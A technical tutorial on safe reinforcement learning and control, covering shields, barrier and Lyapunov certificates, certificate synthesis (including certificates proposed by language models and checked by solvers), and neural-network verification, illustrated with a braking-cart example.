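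These results come from small environments with good models. The grid shields used exact models of their grids. In Seaquest, the policy's only input was the screen, but the shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors for both.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A worst-case shield treats an outcome with a probability of one in a million like any other. In many environments this leaves no permitted action, as in the small tank with levels 1 to 3. Probabilistic shields use a Markov decision process instead, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

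risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation within the remaining h − 1 steps that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky ones.

Suppose that opening the valve of the small tank adds 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and that closing it removes these amounts with the same probabilities. Levels 1 to 3 are safe. Over two steps, opening at level 1 has a risk of 0.09, because the level rises to 2 with probability 0.9, and every action there leads to an unsafe level with probability 0.1. Closing at level 3 also has a risk of 0.09, and each action at level 2 has a risk of 0.1. With h = 2 and δ = 0.1, a shield now exists.

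Its guarantee is much weaker, however. Even a policy that always takes the least risky action has a more than 99% chance of breaking the rule within 100 steps. Over an unlimited horizon, every action has a risk of 1, so a shield computed for that horizon could not distinguish between actions. Each action's risk is also calculated on the assumption that the policy behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A policy that takes a permitted 1% risk a hundred times has a 63% chance of failing, even if a perfectly safe alternative was available each time.

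Pranger and Könighofer tested their software, TempestPy, in two grid worlds. In one, an agent walks past lava on slippery tiles that push it sideways with probability 0.1. With a shield threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrols a fixed route, and the agent must reach its goal without being caught. The shield assumed the worst about the opponent's moves and used a threshold of 0, and the agent soon learned to reach its goal. Without the shield, the agent never learned to avoid capture.

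The software generates the models for these grid worlds automatically. For other environments, an engineer has to write the model and a function that translates observations into the model's states. TempestPy also lists every state separately, which limits it to small models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the handwritten model with one estimated from data that the policy collects. It updates the shield during training, so the shield is no longer a fixed checker. This also puts safety in conflict with exploration, because improving the model may require actions that the current shield forbids.

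### Computing the shield at run time

The shields described so far are offline, meaning that the program rates every action in every state before training begins. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed rating only the actions the agent will choose from next. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction, so the shield can use this time to examine the options there for every position other robots might have reached by then.

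In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured computation time in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the shield has to keep a snake from hitting the other snake or its own body. For horizons of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. For comparison, they cite an offline shield that looked only 10 steps ahead in a similar game and took about six hours to compute.

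Their thresholds come in two forms. An absolute threshold λ permits every option with a risk of at most λ, and only the safest one if none qualifies. A relative threshold δ compares each option with the safest, and permits it if

δ × (risk of the option) ≤ (risk of the safest option).

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits options up to twice as risky as the safest. If the safest corridor has a risk of 2%, the shield permits a corridor with a risk of 3% but not one with 5%. If any corridor has no risk, the shield permits only corridors without risk. A relative threshold always leaves at least one option, but that option may be dangerous.

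Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait at a junction. The horizon also has to reach beyond the next junction, or the shield may let the agent walk into a place where every option is bad.

### Rules that something must keep happening

A rule may require a delivery robot to keep returning to its charger, which is a liveness property. No single action breaks this rule as long as the robot can still reach the charger later. A shield that only blocks violations would therefore let the robot postpone the trip forever.

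Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present shields for all omega-regular rules, a class of rules about infinite traces that covers safety, liveness and many combinations of the two. They need to know in advance which states each action can lead to, but not with what probabilities. From this game graph and the rule, an algorithm computes a template that marks three kinds of actions:

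- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only a finite number of times.
- Live groups, which are sets of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to the states where a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

For the delivery robot, the exits that lead towards the charger could form a live group. The graph thus converts a requirement about the infinite future into one about choices at particular junctions.

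The shield works on policies that assign a probability to each action. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For each co-live action, it counts how often the agent has taken that action and subtracts γ times this count from the action's probability. For each live group, it counts the visits since the agent last took one of the group's actions and adds γ times this count to the probabilities of the actions in the group. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

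Suppose the policy at one junction continues working with probability 0.8 and turns towards the charger with probability 0.2, and that γ and θ are both 0.1. After ten visits without a turn, the unscaled values are 0.8 and 1.2, so the robot turns with probability 0.6. After 70 visits without a turn, the values are 0.8 and 7.2. The probability of continuing has fallen to 0.1, so the shield removes that action and the robot has to turn. With γ = 1, this happens after seven visits. An operator can change γ while the robot runs, for example when its battery is low.

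Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the rule if it starts in the winning region. For some rules, they also prove that a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close as desired to the unshielded policy's, if every state can be reached from every other. The charger rule needs only two priority levels, but computing the template is slow for complex rules because the exponent in the time bound grows with the number of levels.

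They tested the method on 383 random grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, in which a robot had to keep visiting a region that earned it no particular reward. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than a robot whose policy had random deviations added. Raising γ increased the number of visits and lowered the reward, most steeply where the region was far from the rewarding cells. They also trained a policy that landed a simulated spacecraft safely but often missed the landing pad, and used the shield to direct the spacecraft onto the pad. For this they divided the continuous state space into a grid. They present recordings of the landings but no success rates.

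### What training under a shield does to the policy

A policy that trains under a shield collects no data on collisions, so it may never learn to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues examined this with a neural network that played Snake and earned rewards for cutting off its opponent, a risky tactic. They trained four versions for 270,000 steps each. Two of them lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

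| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield (λ = 0.01) | 698 | 906 |
| Shield (λ = 0.01) and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield (λ = 0.5) and penalties | 741 | 925 |

During training, all the shielded versions collided less often and earned higher rewards than the version trained without a shield. When the shield was removed afterward, they won fewer games than that version and collided more often. With a shield in place after training, all four versions performed about equally well, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In this game, then, adding a shield after training worked as well as using one throughout.

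The result without penalties matches the pendulum experiments of Phan and colleagues, in which networks that learned only from replacement actions kept proposing unrecoverable ones. A penalty solved the problem there but helped only partly in Snake. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty came too early for the network to learn much from it. The shield penalises moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded network loses points when it collides.

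*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) is more optimistic, suggesting that agents learn over time to avoid blocked actions and that designers could combine a shield with learned constraints and gradually phase out the shield. The Snake results are evidence against relying on this. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that even a policy that has learned well has no guarantee by itself, because the guarantee covers only the corrected action. Its method tries to make the policy itself safer by alternating between training steps that improve performance on recorded demonstrations and steps that move the policy's outputs towards their corrected versions.

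If the shield stays in place permanently, relying on it need not reduce the policy's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for safety filters, which do the same job as post-posed shields but work directly on continuous states. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment. Every proposed action then has the effect of some safe action, and every safe action passes unchanged, so the policy can achieve exactly what safe policies can achieve. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment is therefore as good as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter remains in place. The theorem applies to the end result of training, not to how long training takes.

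Two approximate filters were tested on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle between walls. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car came to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than two standard training methods without a filter. Final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. The simulating filter also made training much faster on the circle, where high speed near the walls would otherwise have caused many crashes. It made little difference to training speed in the goal task, where the direct route was often safe anyway.

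Training with the filter can also reduce the number of interventions. A policy trained without its filter may keep proposing the same blocked action, causing the chatter seen in Simplex. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots that compete in a touchdown game train and play with the same filter. A robot can lose its advantage over the opponent when the filter overrides it, so the policies learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. This filter searches for the nearest action that a learned critic rates as safe, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. The trusted base therefore contains two more learned functions, and an error in the critic can let an unsafe action through.

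## Barrier and Lyapunov functions as checkable evidence

A shield's algorithm visits every state of a finite model, but the cart's distance and speed vary continuously, so no algorithm can visit all its states. For such systems, control engineers look for a function that assigns a number to each state. If the function satisfies a few inequalities, a short proof shows that the system stays safe or settles at its goal, without anyone having to compute its path. Such a function is a certificate, like the proofs in proof-carrying code.

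### The barrier condition

A barrier function h marks off a safe set, which contains the states with h ≥ 0. It must meet three conditions:

- h ≥ 0 in every state where the system may start;
- h < 0 in every unsafe state;
- ḣ ≥ −αh as the system moves, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant.

The third condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the third condition makes zero or positive, so the product never drops below its initial value h(0). Therefore

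h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) ≥ 0,

and the system never enters an unsafe state.

For the cart, h = d − v²/(2b) is the distance that would remain after full braking. Beyond the wall d is negative, so h is negative too. The distance d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a, which gives

ḣ = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b).

Full braking (a = −b) makes ḣ zero, so the cart can always meet the third condition from inside the safe set. The simpler candidate h = d fails because its rate of change is −v whatever the command. When the cart moves fast near the wall, no command can satisfy the condition.

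The definition of a barrier function varies between papers. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines the safe set by h ≤ 0 and reverses the inequalities. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) uses a condition that applies only on the boundary. Under the sign convention used for the cart, this condition requires ḣ > 0 wherever h = 0. h then cannot become negative, because it would have to pass through zero, where it is rising. The cart does not meet this condition, because full braking on the boundary holds h at zero, so ḣ = 0.

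### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function gives no evidence of progress, since a cart that never moves also stays safe. A Lyapunov function V is evidence that the system settles at a goal state. V is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it is positive and decreasing (V̇ < 0). Dawson and colleagues compare V to energy, since a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest.

The proof is by contradiction. V keeps falling but cannot drop below zero, so it approaches a limit c. Suppose c is positive. The state then stays in the region where V lies between c and its starting value. If that region is closed and bounded, V falls there at a minimum rate k > 0, so it eventually drops below zero, which is impossible. So c = 0, and the state approaches the goal. The proof covers only starting states for which this region lies entirely inside the set where the conditions hold. The states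 from which the system settles at the goal form the goal's region of attraction.

Suppose the cart has to park at a mark. Let x be its position relative to the mark and v its speed in the direction of increasing x, and let the controller command a = −x − v. The function V = x² + xv + v² is positive except at x = v = 0, and

V̇ = (2x + v)v + (x + 2v)(−x − v) = −V.

V therefore decays as e^(−t), so less than 1/20,000 of it remains after 10 seconds. The more obvious candidate, x² + v², fails even though the controller works, because its derivative, −2v², is zero whenever the cart is momentarily at rest away from the mark.

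*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) combines barrier and Lyapunov conditions. Its reach-while-avoid certificate uses a function V that is at most zero at the start, is positive on the boundary of the safe region, and falls at some minimum rate until the system reaches its goal region. V cannot keep falling at that rate forever inside a closed and bounded region, so the system reaches the goal in finite time. The certificate does not cover what happens after that, so the system may leave the goal region and enter an unsafe one. The paper defines further certificates for systems that must stay in the goal region.

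### Filtering the proposed action

At run time, a barrier function can correct a learned policy's commands. In many physical systems the command u enters the dynamics linearly, so that ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state. The rate ḣ is then linear in u as well. In each cycle, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all u in U,

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

Here u₀ is the policy's proposal, U is the set of commands the actuators can deliver, and ∇h is the gradient of h. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the proposal meets the condition, the filter outputs it unchanged; otherwise, the filter outputs the nearest command that does.

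For the cart, the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 16 m from the wall and 10 m/s, h = 16 − 10 = 6. With α = 1, the filter permits at most 5(0.6 − 1) = −2 m/s², so the cart must already brake gently. With α = 2, it permits up to 5(1.2 − 1) = 1 m/s², so if the network proposes 2 m/s², the filter outputs 1 m/s². A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

The filter uses only the present state and the rate of change, while a Simplex design's decision module may have to simulate a whole backup manoeuvre. Dawson and colleagues report that controllers built on certificates can run at least ten times as often as robust model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead while accounting for disturbances.

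The program has a solution only if some command that the actuators can deliver meets the condition. On the cart, full braking always meets it, because h includes the braking limit b. If a wet floor reduced the braking to 3 m/s² while h still used 5, the program would have no solution near the boundary.

Designers can add a Lyapunov condition to the same program. The barrier condition stays strict, while the program can relax the Lyapunov condition for a penalty, so the system can pause its progress to stay safe. However, it can get stuck if every direction towards the goal is unsafe. Dawson and colleagues describe a ground robot that avoids this by switching between heading for its goal and exploring, while meeting the barrier condition in both modes. Both of its certificates are neural networks that take the robot's sensor readings as input, and they were trained in one randomly generated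 environment. The robot then navigated new environments, and in the laboratory it avoided an obstacle thrown in front of it.

### Between two control cycles

The barrier proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but the cart's filter computes a command every 0.5 s and keeps it fixed in between. Suppose α = 2 and the filter passes an acceleration command of 1 m/s². At the start of the cycle, ḣ = −12, which equals the limit −αh. As the cart speeds up, ḣ falls to −12.6, while h shrinks and the limit tightens. At the end of the cycle the cart is 10.875 m from the wall and needs 11.025 m to stop, so it will hit the wall. The decision module's exact test, which allows for the whole cycle, would have allowed at most 0.87 m/s².

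A smaller α does not fix this. If the cart is moving at 0.1 m/s half a metre from the wall, the condition with α = 1 permits it to accelerate toward the wall at almost 20 m/s². Even 3 m/s², held for one cycle, leaves the cart 0.075 m from the wall when it needs 0.256 m to stop.

One remedy is to add a margin m, so that the filter requires ḣ ≥ −αh + m. Suppose the cycle lasts T seconds and ḣ decreases at a rate of at most M while a command is held. Then h stays non-negative throughout the cycle if m = MT/2 and αT ≤ 1. For a motor limited to 2 m/s², M = 2(1 + 2/5) = 2.8 and m = 0.7. With α = 2, the filter now permits an acceleration of 0.65 m/s² at a distance of 16 m and a speed of 10 m/s, and the cart can still stop afterwards.

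With the margin added, no command meets the tightened condition near the wall, once h is below 0.35 m, because even full braking can raise ḣ no higher than zero. The filter then needs a fallback, and full braking works because it keeps h constant. Alternatively, the filter can replace ḣ with the change in h over a whole cycle, which requires a model that predicts the next state.

### Training a network to propose the certificate

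The cart's barrier function came from a formula for stopping distance. For most systems nobody has such a formula, but a neural network can propose the function instead. The certificate can be one of two kinds. The first, which a filter needs, is a function for which every safe state has some acceptable command, and it works with any policy. The second certifies the system under one particular controller, and engineers must check it again whenever they retrain that controller. Edwards and colleagues choose the second kind because solvers handle statements of the form "for every state there is a command" poorly.

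The usual method is a loop, called counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. A learner samples states and trains the candidate function to violate the conditions as little as possible there. It often trains the controller at the same time.
2. An independent solver searches the whole region for a violation. For a barrier function, this is a starting state with h < 0, an unsafe state with h ≥ 0, or a state where h = 0 and ḣ ≤ 0.
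3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the training data and the loop repeats.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a valid certificate.

The solver is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Here the formula is about real numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier function with 10 for a simulated car that had to stay within 5 units of a straight path. The training data came from a grid of 65,536 states, and the solver had to check the states in between.

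Training a barrier function does not by itself show that it is valid. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) first define a loss that is zero only for a valid barrier function. Because this loss depends on the worst state in each region, which takes a lot of computation to find, they train on averages over sampled states instead. They acknowledge that minimising these averages may not give a valid certificate. Their formula also averages before it penalises violations, so a sampled state that satisfies a condition by a wide margin can offset a violation at another.

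Edwards and colleagues built the loop into a tool called Fossil 2.0. A single counterexample teaches a network little, so the tool adds random points around it and follows the gradient to states where the violation is worse. It also rounds the network's coefficients to help the solver. This cannot invalidate the result, because the rounding comes before the check. They ran each benchmark ten times from different random starting points. These are some of the results, with times averaged over successful runs:

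| Property | State variables | Mean time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 | 0.16 s | 100% |
| Given starting set lies in the region of attraction, with a learned controller | 3 | 39 s (slowest 288 s) | 100% |
| Given starting set in two separate parts lies in the region of attraction | 2 | 1.2 s | 50% |
| Safety | 8 | 52 s | 70% |

The certificates had between 4 and 16 neurons per layer, and almost all the controllers were linear, so the results provide little evidence about large neural controllers. A failed run does not show that no valid certificate exists, because the loop is sound but not complete. One of its two solvers, dReal, works with a small numerical tolerance δ and can return false counterexamples that keep the loop from ending. When dReal checks a Lyapunov function, the tool excludes a tiny region around the goal from the check.

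A certificate can be valid and still cover too few starting states to be useful. In 2018 Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause began with a small region around a simulated pendulum's goal state and grew it outwards, sampling new training states near its edge. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains the controller along with the certificate. It bases its sampling on Zubov's equation, whose solution describes the exact region of attraction, and expands the domain step by step.

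### What solvers, grids and samples prove

A solver is one of three common ways to check a finished candidate, and they differ in what a pass establishes:

| Check | Method | What a pass proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Searches the whole region for a violation | The conditions hold in every state of the region | Time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons |
| Lipschitz bound | Tests a grid and limits how much the conditions can change between grid points | The conditions hold in every state of the region | The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
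| Random samples | Tests many states, often with a margin | With a stated confidence, violations are confined to a small share of the region | Violations may remain |

A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function can change per unit of distance. If a condition holds with 0.2 to spare at every grid point and its value changes by at most 4 per unit, it also holds within 0.05 of each point, so points along a line can be 0.1 apart. At 100 points per variable, a grid needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. The constant reflects the steepest change anywhere, so a valid certificate with thin margins may fail this test.

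Random sampling takes the least computation of the three, but the controller may steer the system into the bad states, so failure can be likely even when few states are bad.

In 2022, Dawson and colleagues knew of no effective way to verify certificates with more than about 100 neurons. Methods that bound a network's output over whole blocks of states have since raised that limit. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use such bounds throughout training and need no certificate function. They avoid counterexample loops because it is unclear which points to sample, and how many. For a simulated wheeled robot, they computed a box that contains every state the robot could be in after 22 steps. The box for step 23 lay inside it, so the robot can never leave the step-22 box once it has entered.

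Engineers can also use a certificate that nobody has fully verified. Dawson and colleagues propose a monitor that tracks the certificate's rate of change and switches the system to a fail-safe mode when that rate violates the certificate's condition. This is weaker than a proof, since the fail-safe mode must work from whatever state triggers it. The monitor also cannot detect when the learned function assigns a safe value to an unsafe state.

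### Certificates proposed by language models

A certificate's proposer need not be trustworthy, so it can also be a language model. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a certificate as a formula, together with a control law if the system needs one. A program turns the certificate conditions into separate statements to prove, tests them on sampled states, and then sends each one to SMT solvers or to the proof assistant Lean. Another language-model agent writes the Lean proofs but cannot change the statements, and an audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or non-standard axioms.

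In one of their examples, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a control law. The solvers quickly proved that the commands stay within limits and that h has the right sign on the starting and unsafe sets. They could not prove that ḣ > 0 on the circle h = 0, because the dynamics contain a cosine. Two solvers do not support cosines, a third needs bounded variables, and the fourth ran out of time after 30 seconds. The Lean agent succeeded on its third attempt. On the circle, ḣ is a sum of four terms. The first two add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative, so ḣ ≥ 0.3.

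Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems, 80 of them from earlier papers, allowing up to five proposals and 40 minutes for each. It verified 81 problems, 63 of them without feedback. It verified 57 when limited to the SMT solvers and 60 when limited to Lean. It did best on the problems from earlier papers, verifying 66 of the 80, and it verified 8 of the 14 new high-dimensional systems.

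They also gave the 81 successful certificates to each type of checker separately, with 15 minutes per statement. The times are averages over the certificates that each one verified:

| Systems | SMT solvers alone | Lean alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 with polynomial formulas | 41 verified, 1.7 s | 30 verified, 512 s | 41 verified, 2.5 s |
| 40 with other formulas | 18 verified, 8.3 s | 34 verified, 638 s | 40 verified, 239 s |

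The score in the last column is perfect because the table includes only certificates that the combined system had already verified. The other columns show where each checker fails. Extra time hardly helped the solvers, which verified 58 certificates with 30 seconds per statement and 59 with 15 minutes. With Lean, the difficulty was finding proofs, and error messages helped a great deal. Starting from the same 26 failed first attempts, the agent repaired one proof when told only that the attempt had failed, 17 when shown Lean's raw output, and 21 when given a structured description of the error.

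The older tools' results depend heavily on the exact conditions. Five earlier tools together support 51 of the benchmark problems. They verified 19 under their own conditions, which may leave out a region around the goal or accept answers within a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of these certificates met the unrelaxed conditions, while *LLM2Cert* verified 40 of the 51 problems. The older tools verified two problems that *LLM2Cert* left unresolved. Fossil 2.0, which had succeeded in most runs on its developers' benchmarks, verified 8 of the 49 problems it supports, and 5 of those certificates met the unrelaxed conditions. Cao and colleagues assembled the benchmark and ran the comparison themselves, so independent tests would be valuable.

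The trusted base excludes the language models but still includes a good deal of software. SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates, so the results depend on those solvers, the translation into their input language, and Lean's kernel. The controllers are short formulas, and none of the 81 results certifies a neural-network controller.

### Systems with random disturbances

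Random gusts or sensor noise can make a worst-case barrier impossible, because a large enough disturbance could push the system out of any safe set. A stochastic barrier function limits the probability of this instead. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, require a function B that is never negative, with

- B ≤ γ in every starting state;
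- B ≥ 1 in every unsafe state;
- an expected value of B after the next step that exceeds its present value by at most β, in every safe state.

The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least 1 − (γ + βH). The proof adds β(H − k) to B at step k. The sum starts at γ + βH or less and does not rise on average while the system is safe, so it is a supermartingale until the first unsafe state. If we stop each run at that state, or at step H if there is none, the average of the sum when the runs stop is still at most γ + βH. The sum is at least 1 in every run that ends in an unsafe state and never negative in the others, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most γ + βH.

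With γ = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the bound guarantees a safety probability of at least 89% over 100 steps but gives no guarantee over 1,000. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a barrier network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons for a model of a vehicle and certified a safety probability of at least 87%. An established method that searches only among polynomials certified 0% or ran out of computing resources. The true probability may be much higher than 87%, but the certificate does not rule out failure in 13% of runs, which would be far too many for a vehicle on the road.

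## Verifying the network before it runs

Most of the controllers that solvers and Lean have certified are short formulas. A neural network is also a formula, but one so long that general-purpose solvers handle it poorly. Specialised programs called neural-network verifiers exploit its regular structure. If a verifier proves that a network's output has a required property for every input in a region, the machine doesn't need to check that property at run time for those inputs.

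### What a verifier decides

A verifier receives a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. It decides whether

P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. SAT (satisfiable) means a counterexample exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. UNSAT means none exists, so the property holds.

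For the cart, P could require a distance of 15 to 16 m and a speed of 9 to 10 m/s, and Q could require an acceleration of at most zero. A counterexample would be a state in that box for which the network outputs a positive acceleration. If the answer is UNSAT, the cart can still stop in time by braking after the next cycle, because holding 10 m/s for half a second and then braking takes 15 m.

Conditions are usually linear, such as upper and lower bounds on each number. The stopping distance v²/(2b) is a curve, so engineers have to cover the region around it with many small boxes and run a query for each.

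*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains that a typical verifier reads the network from a file in a format called ONNX and the property from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. Neither format has a formally defined meaning. VNN-LIB also has no way to abbreviate, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for a small image. Users must write the negation of the property themselves, and if they make a mistake, the verifier checks the wrong property. Both file formats and the user's encoding of the property are therefore part of the trusted base.

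Networks that process camera images have a more basic problem, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "every image that shows an aircraft". As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the usual substitute is a small region around each training image. A proof then covers slight changes to those images, but not new scenes.

### Bounds and case splits

Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron has two phases: active if its input is positive, and inactive otherwise. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, can answer the query. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

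Verifiers therefore start with cheap estimates. Consider two neurons that compute

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

They limit y to at most 0.5. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the query is whether y can reach 0.6.

Bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the query, because the method treats the two neurons' inputs as independent. Both neurons receive the same x, so the first cannot output 1 while the second outputs 0.

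A linear relaxation keeps part of that connection. If a neuron's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Here ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, while ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. The difference between these bounds is largest at x = 0.5, which gives y ≤ 0.75. This bound is tighter, but still above 0.6.

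The verifier now splits the query into two cases. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and y cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, and because ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5, y is at most 0.5. Neither case reaches 0.6, so the verifier returns UNSAT without splitting on the other neuron.

In a larger network, the splits form a tree that can double in size with each additional neuron. Tighter bounds keep the tree small because they often show that a neuron has the same phase throughout the region and so needs no split.

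### From ACAS Xu to the current competition

The backup in the F-16 simulations was based on the ACAS Xu networks, the oldest benchmark in this field. Each network uses five measurements, including an intruder's distance and direction, to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, so a naive search would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

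Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Their verifier extended the simplex algorithm for linear programming (unrelated to the Simplex architecture) and split on a ReLU neuron only when necessary. One of the benchmark's properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

Teams now enter their verifiers in a yearly competition with shared benchmarks. Eight teams entered in 2025, when there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The aim of the latest edition, held in Lisbon, was to compare the tools' scalability and speed objectively (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP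 2026)*). The organisers ran every tool on the same type of cloud hardware.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of some of the networks in these benchmarks. One set from 2025 has 12 networks, each with 65 to 198 ReLU neurons, that serve as certificates for control systems. A network that classifies handwritten digits has seven layers of 250 neurons, or about 570,000 weights. Isac and colleagues used a verifier that also produces proofs, and they included every competition benchmark it could reasonably handle. A language model with ten billion parameters is more than 10,000 times as large as the digit classifier.

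### From one decision to the whole run

Proving that each decision satisfies a property does not prove that the whole run is safe. Suppose an ACAS Xu network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn, then left again, while an intruder approaches from straight ahead. Every decision satisfies a property that forbids advising "clear of conflict" in this situation, but the aircraft stays roughly on course for a collision.

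Komendantskaya divides the missing argument into three statements to prove:

1. The network has a certain property.
2. Any network with that property, combined with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, has a corresponding property in physical units.
3. Any controller with the property in physical units keeps the whole system safe.

The conversion in step 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose the training program rescales distances from a range of 0 to 50 m to a range of −1 to 1. The network then receives −0.36 for a distance of 16 m. A query that uses 16 instead covers only inputs the network never receives, so its answer is worthless for the cart.

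Only step 1 involves the particular network, so engineers don't need to repeat the other two steps after retraining. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a language called Vehicle, in which an engineer writes the property once. Vehicle sends step 1 to a verifier and makes the result available to a proof assistant, which carries out the other two steps.

For the cart, a suitable property to verify is the decision module's test from the Simplex design, which requires that the cart can still stop before the wall after one cycle at the commanded acceleration. If a verifier proves this for the network's command in every recoverable state, the same induction applies, and the cart is safe without a decision module. The property is hard to satisfy because one bad command anywhere in the recoverable region makes the answer SAT, even if the cart never reaches that state. The condition is also nonlinear,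 so the verifier needs either the small boxes described above or a suitable linear approximation.

Reachability analysis avoids the remote corners by following only the states that the system can reach. It starts with a set of states, bounds the network's commands over that set, and uses the model of the dynamics to compute a set that contains every possible next state. Suppose that the cart starts 15.9 to 16.1 m from the wall, at 9.9 to 10.1 m/s, and that bound propagation limits the network's command to between −3 and −2 m/s². After half a second, the following ranges contain every possible state:

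| | At the start | After one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 15.9 to 16.1 | 11.10 to 11.53 |
| Speed (m/s) | 9.9 to 10.1 | 8.4 to 9.1 |

Even at 9.1 m/s the cart needs only 8.3 m to stop, so all these states are recoverable. The analysis then repeats the calculation from the new box.

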